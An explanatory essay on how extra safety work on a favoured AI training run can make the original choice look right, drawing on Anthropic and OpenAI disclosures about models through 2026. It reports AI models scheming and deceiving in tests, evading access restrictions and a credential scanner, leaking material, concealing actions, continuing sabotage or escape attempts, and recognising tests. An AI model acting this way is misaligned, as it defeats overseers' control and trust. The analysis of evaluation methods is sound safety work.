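# Self-fulfilling selection of AI training runs: when the favoured run gets more safety work

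## How extra work on a chosen run can make the choice look right

Self-fulfilling selection is a bias that can arise when an organisation picks one of several options on early evidence and then works harder on it. The extra work improves that option, and the people who chose it take the improvement as proof that they chose well. In AI development, the options are often training runs. A training run is one execution of the process that produces a model, with its own data, settings and random seed. Developers compare runs during training and decide which ones deserve more compute, staff time, tuning and safety work. Safety work here means safety training, safety testing and fixing the problems that the tests find. The same bias can arise when developers choose between architectures or training methods.

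Suppose two runs, A and B, both have a true safety score of 60, on a scale where higher is safer. A noisy early test scores A at 63 and B at 59, so the developer gives A a full programme of safety work, which adds 10 points, and B a light one, which adds 2. A finishes at 70 and B at 62. A's early 4-point lead was noise and its final 8-point lead came from the extra safety work, but in hindsight the early test seems to have picked the better run.

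### The missing score

Write $Y_A(h)$ for A's score after high effort and $Y_B(l)$ for B's score after low effort. The developer observes the gap between these two. Adding and subtracting $Y_B(h)$, the score B would have reached with the full programme, splits the gap in two:

$$Y_A(h) - Y_B(l) = [Y_A(h) - Y_B(h)] + [Y_B(h) - Y_B(l)]$$

The first bracket compares the two runs after the same amount and kind of work. The second is the points B missed by receiving less work. If full work would also have raised B's score by 10 points, $Y_B(h)$ is 70 and the gap of 8 breaks down into 0 + 8. If B would have gained 14, more than A did, the sum is −4 + 12, and the developer promoted the wrong run. If B would have gained nothing beyond its 2 points, A was the right choice.

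| B's gain from full work | $Y_B(h)$ | Equal-effort difference (A minus B) | Effect of B's missing work | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 10 | 70 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 14 | 74 | −4 | 12 | 8 |

The last column is the same in every row. A more precise final test would not help, because the missing score is for a model that nobody built.

A causal diagram of the situation has four nodes: true quality, early score, effort and final score. True quality affects both scores. The early score affects effort, because the developer allocates work by it, and effort affects the final score. Outside noise also affects the early score. The early and final scores can therefore agree both because good runs tend to score well each time and because runs that scored well the first time receive more work before the second. A developer who notices that early leaders usually finish first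 is seeing these two effects combined, though with A and B only the second is present. True quality is also a confounder, because it influences both how much work a run receives and how well it scores, so simply comparing heavily worked and lightly worked runs would also misstate the value of the work.

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) study a medical version of this, in which a clinic uses a model to predict how patients will fare and treats only those with a good forecast. They prove that if the treatment helps every group of patients, the model will separate good outcomes from bad ones at least as well after the clinic adopts it as before. The proof covers a simple setting, with two groups of patients and a clinic that previously treated everyone or no one. There, the result holds however accurate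 the model was to begin with, so a poor predictor can appear confirmed in this way just as a good one can.

Their motivating example is hypothetical, but it closely matches the −4 + 12 row. A cancer centre reserves palliative radiotherapy for the patients it expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre withdraws treatment from the patients radiation would have helped. Those patients' survival gets worse, and the difference between the groups widens as the model predicted.

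### Merton's prophecy

*The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, by the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948), gave the general pattern its name. In Merton's parable, set in 1932, a rumour that a solvent bank is insolvent leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. Afterwards "the prophet will cite the actual course of events as proof" of having been right. Merton applied the idea mainly to race in the United States. White officials who believed Black people inferior withheld funds for Black students' education, then pointed to the small number of Black graduates as evidence for the belief. Mississippi at the time spent five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil.

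*The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) describes something similar among researchers, and takes its name from the line in Matthew's gospel that everyone who has shall be given more. Famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, and centres with strong records receive far larger resources, which attract the most promising students. Merton linked part of this to the earlier idea, because readers expect a paper by an eminent scientist to matter, so they study it more carefully and get more out of it.

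Merton's definition requires the initial belief to be false. This fits the bank example but not quite that of A and B, where the belief that A was better was no more likely to be true than false, though the developer took it for a finding. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, widens the definition to include arbitrary beliefs and adds that the people involved must misread the cause, thinking their belief reflected reality when it helped to create it. On this account, a developer who favours A, records having done so and credits the 8 points to the extra work has not made that mistake.

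Biggs also suggests a test, which is to change the belief and see whether the outcome changes with it. If the noise had gone the other way, with 59 for A and 63 for B, the developer would have given B the full programme. In the version where both runs respond equally, B would have finished at 70 and A at 62, and the developer would be as sure of B as it is of A.

### Unequal effort, luck and closer testing

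Unlike the other things that can distort a comparison between runs, unequal effort changes the model. A's extra points are real because the extra work made the model safer, but it is a mistake to credit them to the run. People who assess clinical trials call this problem performance bias, which Higgins, Altman and Sterne (2017), in *Assessing risk of bias in included studies*, define as systematic differences in the care that groups receive, apart from the treatment under study.

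The winner's curse is the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to overstate quality, because luck helped it come first. It distorts the score without changing the model. A's first score of 63 was 3 points too high, and the developer picked A because of those 3 points. With two equally good runs and independent, normally distributed test noise, the higher score overstates the truth by about 0.56 standard deviations on average, and the excess grows with the number of candidates. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, point out that the curse is worst when many models compete and the gaps between them are small.

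The chosen run's score tends to be more inflated when the test used to choose it is small. According to Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, developers typically choose among versions of a language model on a single pass over a limited test set, because generating and checking answers is expensive. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the inflation in a related setting. They had language models rewrite their own instructions over many rounds, kept whichever version scored better on a small set of questions, and also scored the results on held-out questions that were not used for selection. The final score on the selection questions exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These figures are for rewritten instructions, not training runs, so they do not carry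 over directly, but picking the highest score has the same statistical effect in both cases.

Without further work on A or B, the winner's curse would undermine the developer's confidence, because an accurate second test would give both runs a score of 60 and the lead would vanish. Unequal work on the two runs prevents this. The curse also makes the benefit of the work look smaller, since A seems to have gained 7 points (from 63 to 70) when it really gained 10. Chen and Li use this effect when judging updates to a model that won an earlier selection. Luck in the old score reduces the new version's measured gain, so reusing the old scores lowers the risk of approving an update that is no better. The drawback is that a lucky winner may also become hard to replace. Hu and Tang raise this possibility, which they call lock-in, but their experiments do not isolate it.

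Closer testing finds more faults, which can make the better-tested option look worse, so this detection effect often works against the other two. Epidemiologists call it surveillance bias. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) describes it as a difference in how often a condition appears that comes from changes in detection rather than from the actual risk. The clearest numbers are for blood clots after surgery. *Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) analysed nearly 955,000 surgical discharges from 2,786 American hospitals. The adjusted clot rate was 5.0 per 1,000 in the quarter of hospitals that scanned patients least (32 scans per 1,000 patients) and 13.5 per 1,000 in the quarter that scanned most (167 scans per 1,000). Hospitals with more marks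 of quality, such as accreditations, took preventive measures slightly more often but still reported more clots than the rest, 6.4 per 1,000 against 4.8.

Something similar could easily happen to a favoured run. Suppose A, the favoured run, and B each contain 40 faults. Testers find 30 faults in two months on A and 5 in a week on B, so A has the worse record. If the developer then repairs the faults they found, A becomes the safer model, but its published list of faults is still longer. Whether the favoured run looks better or worse than it deserves therefore depends on whether the developer counts faults found or measures behaviour after repair, and on how evenly the testers examined the two runs.

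### What the final scores can settle

Suppose A scores 70 and B scores 62, and the developer only wants to know which finished model to release. If the final tests are sound, A is the better choice even if the two runs received unequal work, because a point gained through repairs protects users as well as a point that was there from the start. Sound tests are held out, since a model can improve on questions its trainers have worked from without improving elsewhere, and they examine both models equally thoroughly.

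The final scores cannot show whether A was the better run, or came from the better architecture or method, because they don't include $Y_B(h)$, the score B would have reached with the same extra work. This matters because developers apply what they learn from one model to the next. A team that treats 70 against 62 as proof that A's method was better will start its next model with that method.

A claim that one run is better also has to specify a level of effort. Take the version in which B gains 14 points from full work, and assume that light work would have added 2 points to either run. The two tie at 62 after light work, B leads by 4 after full work, and neither result is the true one. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) accepts this and treats a training method's tuning procedure as part of the method, so one algorithm with two tuning procedures counts as two methods.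 It also concedes that effort is close to impossible to measure. A researcher who tries 1,000 methods on a handful of tasks and reports one that works "without much tuning" has arguably done the tuning by searching. The paper argues that this hidden effort should not matter if the resulting algorithm performs well on new tasks. That seems right for choosing a tool, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether a neglected alternative would have done as well with the same attention.

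Over years, favouring an approach can also change the tests used to judge it. Dotan and Milli (2020) argue in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that as deep learning became prominent, researchers shifted towards evaluating models where data and computing power are plentiful, the conditions in which deep learning does best. In the diagram, this adds an arrow from effort to the choice of test, so even a comparison with equal effort could favour the incumbent.

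### The case for concentrating effort

Putting most of the work into one run can still be reasonable. Compute and people who can find and repair dangerous behaviour are both scarce, so an even split could leave a developer with two half-checked models. The model that will reach the public needs the safety work most, because repairing one that never leaves the laboratory protects hardly anyone. Doctors face the same choice when they reserve scarce ventilators in a pandemic for patients with a good prognosis, an example given by van Amsterdam and colleagues. In their analysis, a clinic that previously treated no one does good by treating the patients with the best forecasts, as long as the treatment helps them. The policy is sound even though it makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

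Early scores are usually somewhat informative too. Suppose the true quality of runs varies with a standard deviation of 3 points and the test noise has the same spread, both normally distributed. A measured lead of 4 points then implies an expected true lead of 2 points and a chance of about 75% that the leader is better. Backing A on those odds is reasonable. But the developer should not treat the final 8-point gap as fresh evidence and become more than 75% confident, because a gap of about that size would have appeared whichever run received the work.

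A weakness in the case for concentration is that it assumes the leading run is the one to work on, when the return on safety work depends on which run would improve more. The leader and the one that would improve more were different patients in the radiotherapy example, and they are different runs in the last row of the table, where full work on B would have produced a model at 74. A developer can find out which run would improve more only by spending effort on one it expects to drop. Merton faced the same trade-off in science and left it unresolved, asking how much duplicated effort on a problem is worthwhile before the next attempt adds too little.

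No public study appears to have measured self-fulfilling selection in the safety of frontier runs, the runs that produce the most capable models of their time. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) make a related argument in *Making Intelligence*, but they do not measure the effect. They compare machine learning with schools that sort pupils by IQ, give the groups different resources and then treat later scores as proof that the sorting was right. They also observe that researchers have spent far more hours on neural networks than on the alternatives, and that adjusting for computing budgets cannot correct for this. To measure the bias, a developer would have to record the runs' early scores, put a rejected run through the same full programme of safety work as the chosen one, and give both finished models the same held-out tests. Until someone does this, the size of the effect on safety is unknown,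 and so is its net direction, because closer testing can count against the favoured run. The available evidence is indirect and comes partly from fields where researchers did equalise the effort, and partly from what AI developers disclose about the models they tested, repaired and released.

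## Claude models tested and corrected before release

Anthropic discloses a good deal about how each of its Claude models changes before release, mainly in system cards, which report a model's capabilities and safety tests. It describes early versions that misbehaved, the repairs it made, and the finished model's scores. These accounts follow one run at a time and compare it with older Claude models, so they cannot supply the missing score $Y_B(h)$. They do show how much safety work can change a single model, and how much evidence of safety a good score provides after that work.

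### From snapshot to released model

Anthropic saves copies of a model, called snapshots, at various points in training and tests them. According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, it began doing this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. For the new models, it tested several snapshots that had gone through broad safety training. It also tested "helpful-only" snapshots without that training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. Staff passed their findings to the team in charge of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, and that team tried to improve the next version.

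Anthropic compiled the scores of all the snapshots into one report for its leadership to judge dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, because some snapshots did better in biology and others in cybersecurity. The winner's curse does little harm here, since a lucky high score would, if anything, lead to stronger precautions. Other published results are for the released model unless Anthropic specifies a different version.

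Opus 4 was the first Claude model to undergo a broad alignment assessment, which tests whether a model behaves as intended, including under pressure. Early snapshots often complied when a system prompt (a developer's top-level instructions to the model) asked for harmful behaviour, and they complied almost every time in a set of tests with deceptive applications. Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It did not think the omission was the only cause, and it needed several kinds of changes to training to bring the final model's rate of compliance back down to that of earlier Claude models.

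A developer comparing this snapshot with one from another run at the same stage might have attributed a bad score to the run itself, when the missing dataset was partly responsible. Early scores partly reflect the work a run has already received, so self-fulfilling selection can begin by accident, before anyone has decided to favour a run.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, also tested an early Opus 4 snapshot. The snapshot schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic attributed most of this behaviour to the compliance problem, which it had not yet fixed, and added that most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Anthropic had no results from the same tests on the final model, but concluded from similar scenarios in its own audits that the final model behaved roughly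 like other deployed models. That may well be right, but rerunning Apollo's tests would have provided stronger evidence by comparing the model's behaviour on the same prompts before and after the repairs.

### Claude Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

The most detailed example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested that it would be unusually capable, so Anthropic added safety work. For the first time, the company held a model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review, in which staff from several teams ran about a dozen sets of checks in parallel. They found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, and Anthropic released the first version to its staff on 24 February.

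In the example of runs A and B, the developer gave A more safety work because A looked safer. Here, an early sign of capability led to extra work because the model might be dangerous. Later comparisons have the same problem in both cases, because an early impression of the model helped decide how much safety work it received.

The review missed the worst behaviour. Anthropic observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. Broadly, the model went to reckless lengths to finish a task someone had given it. It got around access restrictions, made internal material public or disrupted other people's work, and in rare cases it tried to conceal what it had done. All the severe incidents, and nearly all the significant ones, came from earlier versions. Anthropic says its review did not catch this because the behaviour was rare and tended to appear in long working sessions that are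 hard for automated testers to imitate, because only a small group had access, and because a 24-hour limit drew attention to the most obvious failures.

Anthropic then changed the training at several points and tested again. It built a simulated test in which the model has a difficult task, little time, no human to ask, and an incentive to take destructive shortcuts. The final version took destructive actions in 0.3% of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example by giving up without looking for a safe alternative. Both rates were clearly lower than for any previous model. The final version also improved on almost every safety measure in the automated audit. In that audit, one AI model probes another in about 2,300 sessions, and a judge model scores the results. The final version still took reckless shortcuts in many lower-stakes settings.

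The absence of severe incidents in the final version is limited evidence that they became less frequent. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups by earlier versions in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. Even if the true rate had stayed at one in a million, a few hundred thousand new transcripts would usually contain no case. A developer would need about three million transcripts without a case to be 95% confident that the rate had dropped below one in a million. The number of incidents also depends on how long people used each version and what they used it for.

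An external test offers a more direct before-and-after comparison. The testers placed each of two unreleased snapshots of the model in the middle of a task in which it appeared to have already begun undermining AI safety research, and recorded how often it actively continued. The earlier snapshot continued in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, the previous frontier model. All the training between the two snapshots contributed to the 5-point improvement, and safety work was only part of that training. Without this setup, the testers saw no attempts to compromise research, but they advised caution about that result because the model could often tell these tests from real use.

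### How far the tests leaked into training

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a companion report on Mythos Preview, uses the term "Goodharting" for learning to pass a test without behaving better elsewhere. This can happen even if the test questions never enter the training data, because staff who keep adjusting the training and checking the same score can end up fitting the model to the test.

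Anthropic states that it did not directly train Mythos Preview on its alignment audits, or on the systems that monitor the model in training and in use. It did act on what they found, so their results influenced training indirectly. To limit the damage, it keeps three kinds of material apart:

- The audits and monitoring serve to discover problems, and staff do not tune repairs against them.
- When a problem turns up, staff build a small fixed test that recreates it, and they try out repairs on that test.
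- The training data for the repair comes from a third source, which differs from both.

After the incidents in early internal use, Anthropic added several training environments (practice tasks with automatic rewards). They tempt the model to take privileges it lacks, to clean up or work around obstacles destructively, or to do more than the user asked, and they penalise it for doing so. They give no reward for completing the task, so the model has less to gain from misbehaving more discreetly. Staff built the environments without checking them against any evaluation, deliberately made them different from the evaluations, and did not try to recreate the workplace settings where the incidents had happened. Anthropic therefore regards any improvement in those workplace settings as good behaviour that carried over to new situations.

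In about 8% of episodes of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, a technical error gave the code that assigns rewards access to the model's private reasoning. Rewards may therefore have shaped that reasoning, which could affect the tests because testers read it for signs of hidden intentions. Anthropic does not know how much this affected the final model. The same error occurred in training Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, so it probably distorts comparisons with them less than it distorts assessments of any single model.

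The separation had been looser a year earlier. Opus 4's reinforcement learning included a small number of prompts derived from Anthropic's audit. Anthropic expected little effect on the results, since the auditor adapts to the model's answers, but added new audit instructions as a precaution. In a bigger, accidental leak, about 150,000 transcripts from an earlier Anthropic experiment on deceptive models entered the pretraining data, and early snapshots sometimes imitated them. Anthropic largely trained out the imitation, but it could no longer rely on tests related to that experiment.

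Anthropic considers the risk of overfitting low for Mythos Preview, which seems reasonable given how it built the new environments. But its audits and monitoring are not fully held out, because Anthropic repairs a model that fails the audit and then audits it again. The 0.3% result has a milder form of the same weakness, because Anthropic designed that test for the kind of recklessness that the new environments penalise, though the test used different scenarios.

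### Comparisons with older models

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had released so far, on essentially every dimension it could measure. Opus 4.6 corresponds to run B in this comparison. Anthropic had already released it, and it did not receive the repairs based on the Mythos Preview incidents. The company credits the improvement both to changes in training and to the more capable model's better judgement. These roughly match the effect of extra work and the merit of the run itself, which the equation in the previous section separates. Anthropic does not estimate how much each contributed.

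Anthropic reports that earlier versions of the new model were already less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6, before Anthropic had made some of its most effective changes to training. So at least some of the advantage came before those changes. It may still have come from safety work, because the early versions had already received some safety training and Anthropic's methods may have improved since Opus 4.6. On the research-sabotage test, the new model did worse than Opus 4.6, by 9 points at the earlier snapshot and by 4 at the later one. Nobody knows what Opus 4.6 would have scored after the same additional training.

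Building tests from past failures can also bias a comparison, because developers tend to know the old model's faults better than the new one's. Some audit sessions started from real conversations in which Opus 4.6 or an earlier Mythos Preview had behaved badly. Anthropic pointed out that a new model with equally serious faults in different situations would look better than it is. It expected the effect to be small because it had drawn the conversations from both models. In a related test, staff restarted real coding sessions just before a destructive action and let each model continue. Mythos Preview behaved less destructively whichever model had produced the original session, but the size of its lead depended heavily on which model that was.

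Raw incident counts can make a model look worse than it is. People gave Mythos Preview more access than earlier models and supervised it less often. As a result, Anthropic saw more incidents, even though, by its own measures, the model acted recklessly less often.

Later Claude models have not improved steadily on these measures. In June 2026, Anthropic rated the behaviour of Claude Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 followed in September, and Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. These regressions suggest that continued work on each model does not always lead to better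 published scores. The scores were published without a measure of how much safety work each model received, so they do not show whether the weaker results came from the training runs or from the amount of that work.

Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced them on 9 November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on their system card, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no meaningful difference between its summary of the training and those in earlier cards. Outside evaluators still do some of their testing on early versions. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, used a snapshot known as "Model 3 Early" to assess how well Mythos 5.2 can do AI research. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release.

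### Passing by construction

Soon after the Opus 4 card appeared, a critic objected to the whole procedure. If a developer runs the same tests on successive snapshots, adjusts the training until the model passes most of them and then releases the result, the released model will pass by construction, and its good scores would be little evidence that it is aligned. A deceptive model that recognised the tests and behaved well in order to be released would also pass, as would a model that had learned to behave only in the tested situations. The critic suspected that the card would have looked much the same if Opus 4 had been deceptive.

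Two people who co-wrote the alignment assessment replied. One said that the tests were not a fixed set, because the testers had adapted their methods to the model, and that the team had not iterated very hard against the assessment for this release. This co-author conceded that adaptive testing does not remove the problem, because a developer can also keep iterating until its best testers stop finding anything. The co-author also stressed that the assessment was not a safety case, meaning a structured argument that a model is safe to release. The co-author thought Opus 4 was safe to release because it was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and said the evidence for that was in other parts of the card.

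The other co-author admitted that the team had not fully separated training from testing, since it had not saved any tests until the end. When the team had relied heavily on one test in training, it gave more weight to others. It stopped once it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to delay the launch. The early snapshots also reassured this co-author, who thought a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some point in its development.

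Anthropic's publications support part of these replies. For example, Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to escape the company's control if it believed it had already begun one. Anthropic added training against this only very late, and released the model with the behaviour largely intact. A developer that kept training until the model passed every test would have had no such failure to report. But this also means that Anthropic did not require the model to pass every test before release, so readers have to judge how serious each failure is.

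The argument from slip-ups is less reliable for newer models because they more often recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The figures for three other recent models were 36%, 35% and 32%. The choice could be harmless, and a model may behave just as well when it believes a situation is real. But, as cheema complains, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without one, it is hard to know how far the audit scores apply outside the audit.

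### Selecting with a test or training against it

Whether passing an alignment test means anything depends on what the developer does after a failure. An example that circulated among alignment researchers in March 2025 illustrates this. A developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, but a run based on a randomly chosen idea has only a 10% chance of producing one. The developer also has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

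Suppose the developer discards every model that fails and trains a new one with another random idea. Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass. So half of the passing models are aligned, and a pass raises the developer's confidence that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. Since 18% of models pass, the developer needs 5.6 runs on average to get a passing model.

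Suppose the developer instead trains against the test, penalising the model whenever it fails. The example assumes that a small change would let a misaligned model pass while remaining misaligned, and training may make only that change. In that case, nearly all of the 900 misaligned models would pass along with the 100 aligned ones, and a passing model would have about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without the test. Unlike the 50%, which follows from the arithmetic, this 10% is a guess about how training would change the model.

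A second test can help a great deal if it is independent of the first and has played no part in training or selection. Of the 180 models left after the developer discarded those that failed the first test, 90 were aligned and 90 were misaligned. A second test of the same accuracy would pass 81 of the aligned models and 9 of the misaligned ones, so a model that passed both tests would have a 90% chance of being aligned.

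| What the developer does | Chance that a passing model is aligned | Average number of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Trains against the test | About 10% | 1 |
| Discards failures on one test | 50% | 5.6 |
| Discards failures on two independent tests | 90% | 11.1 |

Independence is a strong requirement. It means that a misaligned model that has passed one test is no more likely than other misaligned models to pass the next. If the misaligned models that pass are those that can detect testing, a second test of the same kind would catch far fewer of them than an independent test would.

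Anthropic's practice lies somewhere between discarding and training against the test. It repairs a model that fails, but it tries to find the cause and uses training data unlike the test. Such repairs can do something that discarding cannot, which is to make a given run more likely to be aligned. Bayes' rule shows how the two effects combine:

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

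If the developer discards models that fail, the right-hand side is 1/9 × 9, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. Training against the test pushes the last fraction towards 1, because misaligned models also learn to pass, but it may raise the fraction before it by making more models aligned. If repairs made 60% of runs aligned and every model then passed, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, and the developer would need one run instead of an average of 5.6.

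But the developer could not tell this from the test, because models would pass every time whether the repairs had raised the share of aligned runs to 60% or left it at 10%. Safety work can thus make a model much safer while making its score useless as evidence of that. A developer who then takes the good score as evidence that the model is aligned makes one mistake, and crediting the score to the original choice of run adds a second.

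Discarding failures depends on a reasonable supply of good training ideas and a fairly accurate test. If only 1% of runs were aligned, and aligned models were twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model would have about a 2% chance of being aligned. A developer can also hardly afford to throw away five or ten frontier runs, though some models remain unreleased, such as the "Model 2" covered by Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026).

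The example also assumes that the ideas succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely when the same people come up with all of them using similar methods and data. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt would still have a 50% chance of being aligned. That chance would fall to 10% for a pass after one failure and to about 1% after two, because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work. A developer who kept retraining until a model passed would end up with an aligned model only 10% of the time, no more often than without the test. Interpreting a pass therefore requires knowing how many runs failed before it and how similar they were.

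## Paused, restarted and unreleased runs at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

AI companies usually publish safety results for the models they release and say little about the runs they stop, replace or keep for internal use. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed some of what happened to such runs. Most of these disclosures came after the companies' models had got out of test environments. The companies disclosed which runs received extra safety work and roughly why, but seldom how much work each run received.

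### OpenAI's August slowdown

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. Eleven days later, it reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for deployment while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and OpenAI was using smaller runs and tests to study its models' behaviour, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment.

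OpenAI divided the new safety work mainly by capability:

| Models or runs | What OpenAI required or changed in August |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the most capable models | Core alignment techniques at more stages of training |
| Models at least as capable as Sol, another OpenAI model | New monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools |
| Astra | The same monitoring for every use with tools, and the strictest security |
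| Models less capable than Sol | Outside the new monitoring requirement |

The alignment techniques include better detecting unsafe behaviour when the training process assigns rewards, training models to be honest about what they did, and discouraging them from exploiting flaws in the rewards. The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which can alert staff.

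OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, though this varies widely between tasks. Inference is the computation used to run a model, including when it attempts tasks during training. If the total compute for inference and monitoring is fixed, adding the monitor leaves room for about a sixth less of the monitored work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and the new monitoring, in remarks quoted on Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

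As with Claude Mythos Preview, signs of dangerous capability prompted the extra safety work. If Astra later behaves better than a less capable model, the policy may be one reason. Safety work is also hard to assign to individual runs, because the largest run will presumably benefit from what OpenAI learns on the smaller ones.

Outsiders have to take the stated reason for a pause largely on trust. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article from the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, that online commenters suspected laboratories might start citing safety to explain runs that were going badly. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the company gave specific security reasons. But the suspicion matters to anyone learning from a list of stopped runs, because a run that stopped for poor performance is weak evidence about safety.

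### The run OpenAI abandoned in September

OpenAI announced a second training pause on 25 September, after an AI agent in a training environment got around network restrictions and reached an outside service. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to the Associated Press story in KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported on OpenAI's disclosure in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). It said OpenAI had decided not to restart the run, even though the run's rewards already penalised this kind of escape, and planned a new run with more alignment measures. A month later, OpenAI had resumed training its most advanced models with tighter security and no internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

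If the new run turns out safer, its score will not show whether the new run or the new safety work helped, because both changed together, as they did between A and B. Separating the two would require a score for a new run trained with the old measures, and OpenAI would have had little reason to produce one after deciding that those measures were not enough.

Comparing the number of escapes would be even less informative than comparing scores, because OpenAI also changed the environment, and the same model has fewer ways to escape a sealed environment than a leaky one.

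A replacement run may also go better by chance alone, since developers replace runs in which something went wrong. Suppose, using invented percentages, that every run has a 20% chance of a serious escape. A replacement would avoid one 80% of the time, or 90% of the time if better safety work halved the risk. A clean second run is therefore only 1.125 times as likely with the improvement as without it, which is hardly any evidence that the improvement worked. The same problem arises whenever serious incidents are uncommon.

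Close monitoring may also have contributed to the decision to abandon the first run. 北京商报 reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes of the escape, and that reviewers received it three minutes later. A less closely monitored run with the same tendency might have continued and finished with a cleaner record. The detection effect can therefore end a favoured run as well as make it look worse.

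OpenAI had handled an earlier case differently, by repairing the model instead of replacing it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes an internal model that had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry and could work alone for very long periods. Once, when a security scanner blocked the model after detecting a login credential, the model split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them later. OpenAI withdrew access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long sessions, began monitoring whole sessions and gave users more control. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

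Because so much changed at once, that good record cannot show which changes mattered. OpenAI did test the new safeguards more directly by rerunning a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. OpenAI may also have repaired the model because it was unusually capable. It might have dropped a less capable model with the same faults, and that model would then have looked like the worse run.

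Anthropic tried to isolate the effect of one kind of safety work when it studied why Claude Mythos 5 had misread evidence during a cybersecurity test. It found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced this biased reasoning on a held-out evaluation. This is better evidence about the training than a comparison between two whole generations of models, but Anthropic concluded only that the added environments may explain part of the improvement in its newer models.

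### Anthropic's Model 2

Constantin reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026) that Anthropic saw no need for a pause in mid-August. By late September, according to 北京商报, the company had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and suspended non-essential training. The safety work a run receives can therefore depend on when the run takes place, regardless of its early scores.

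Anthropic's August Risk Report covers Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released, and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Model 2 appears somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic observed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, but the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. Staff used both models heavily for coding, data generation and largely autonomous tasks.

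The two models would make an interesting pair for studying self-fulfilling selection, since they are close in capability and Anthropic chose only one for release. But Anthropic did not necessarily reject Model 2 in favour of the other. It told Axios that it routinely trains and tests many exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. The fact that Model 2 was not released therefore does not suggest that it failed a safety test.

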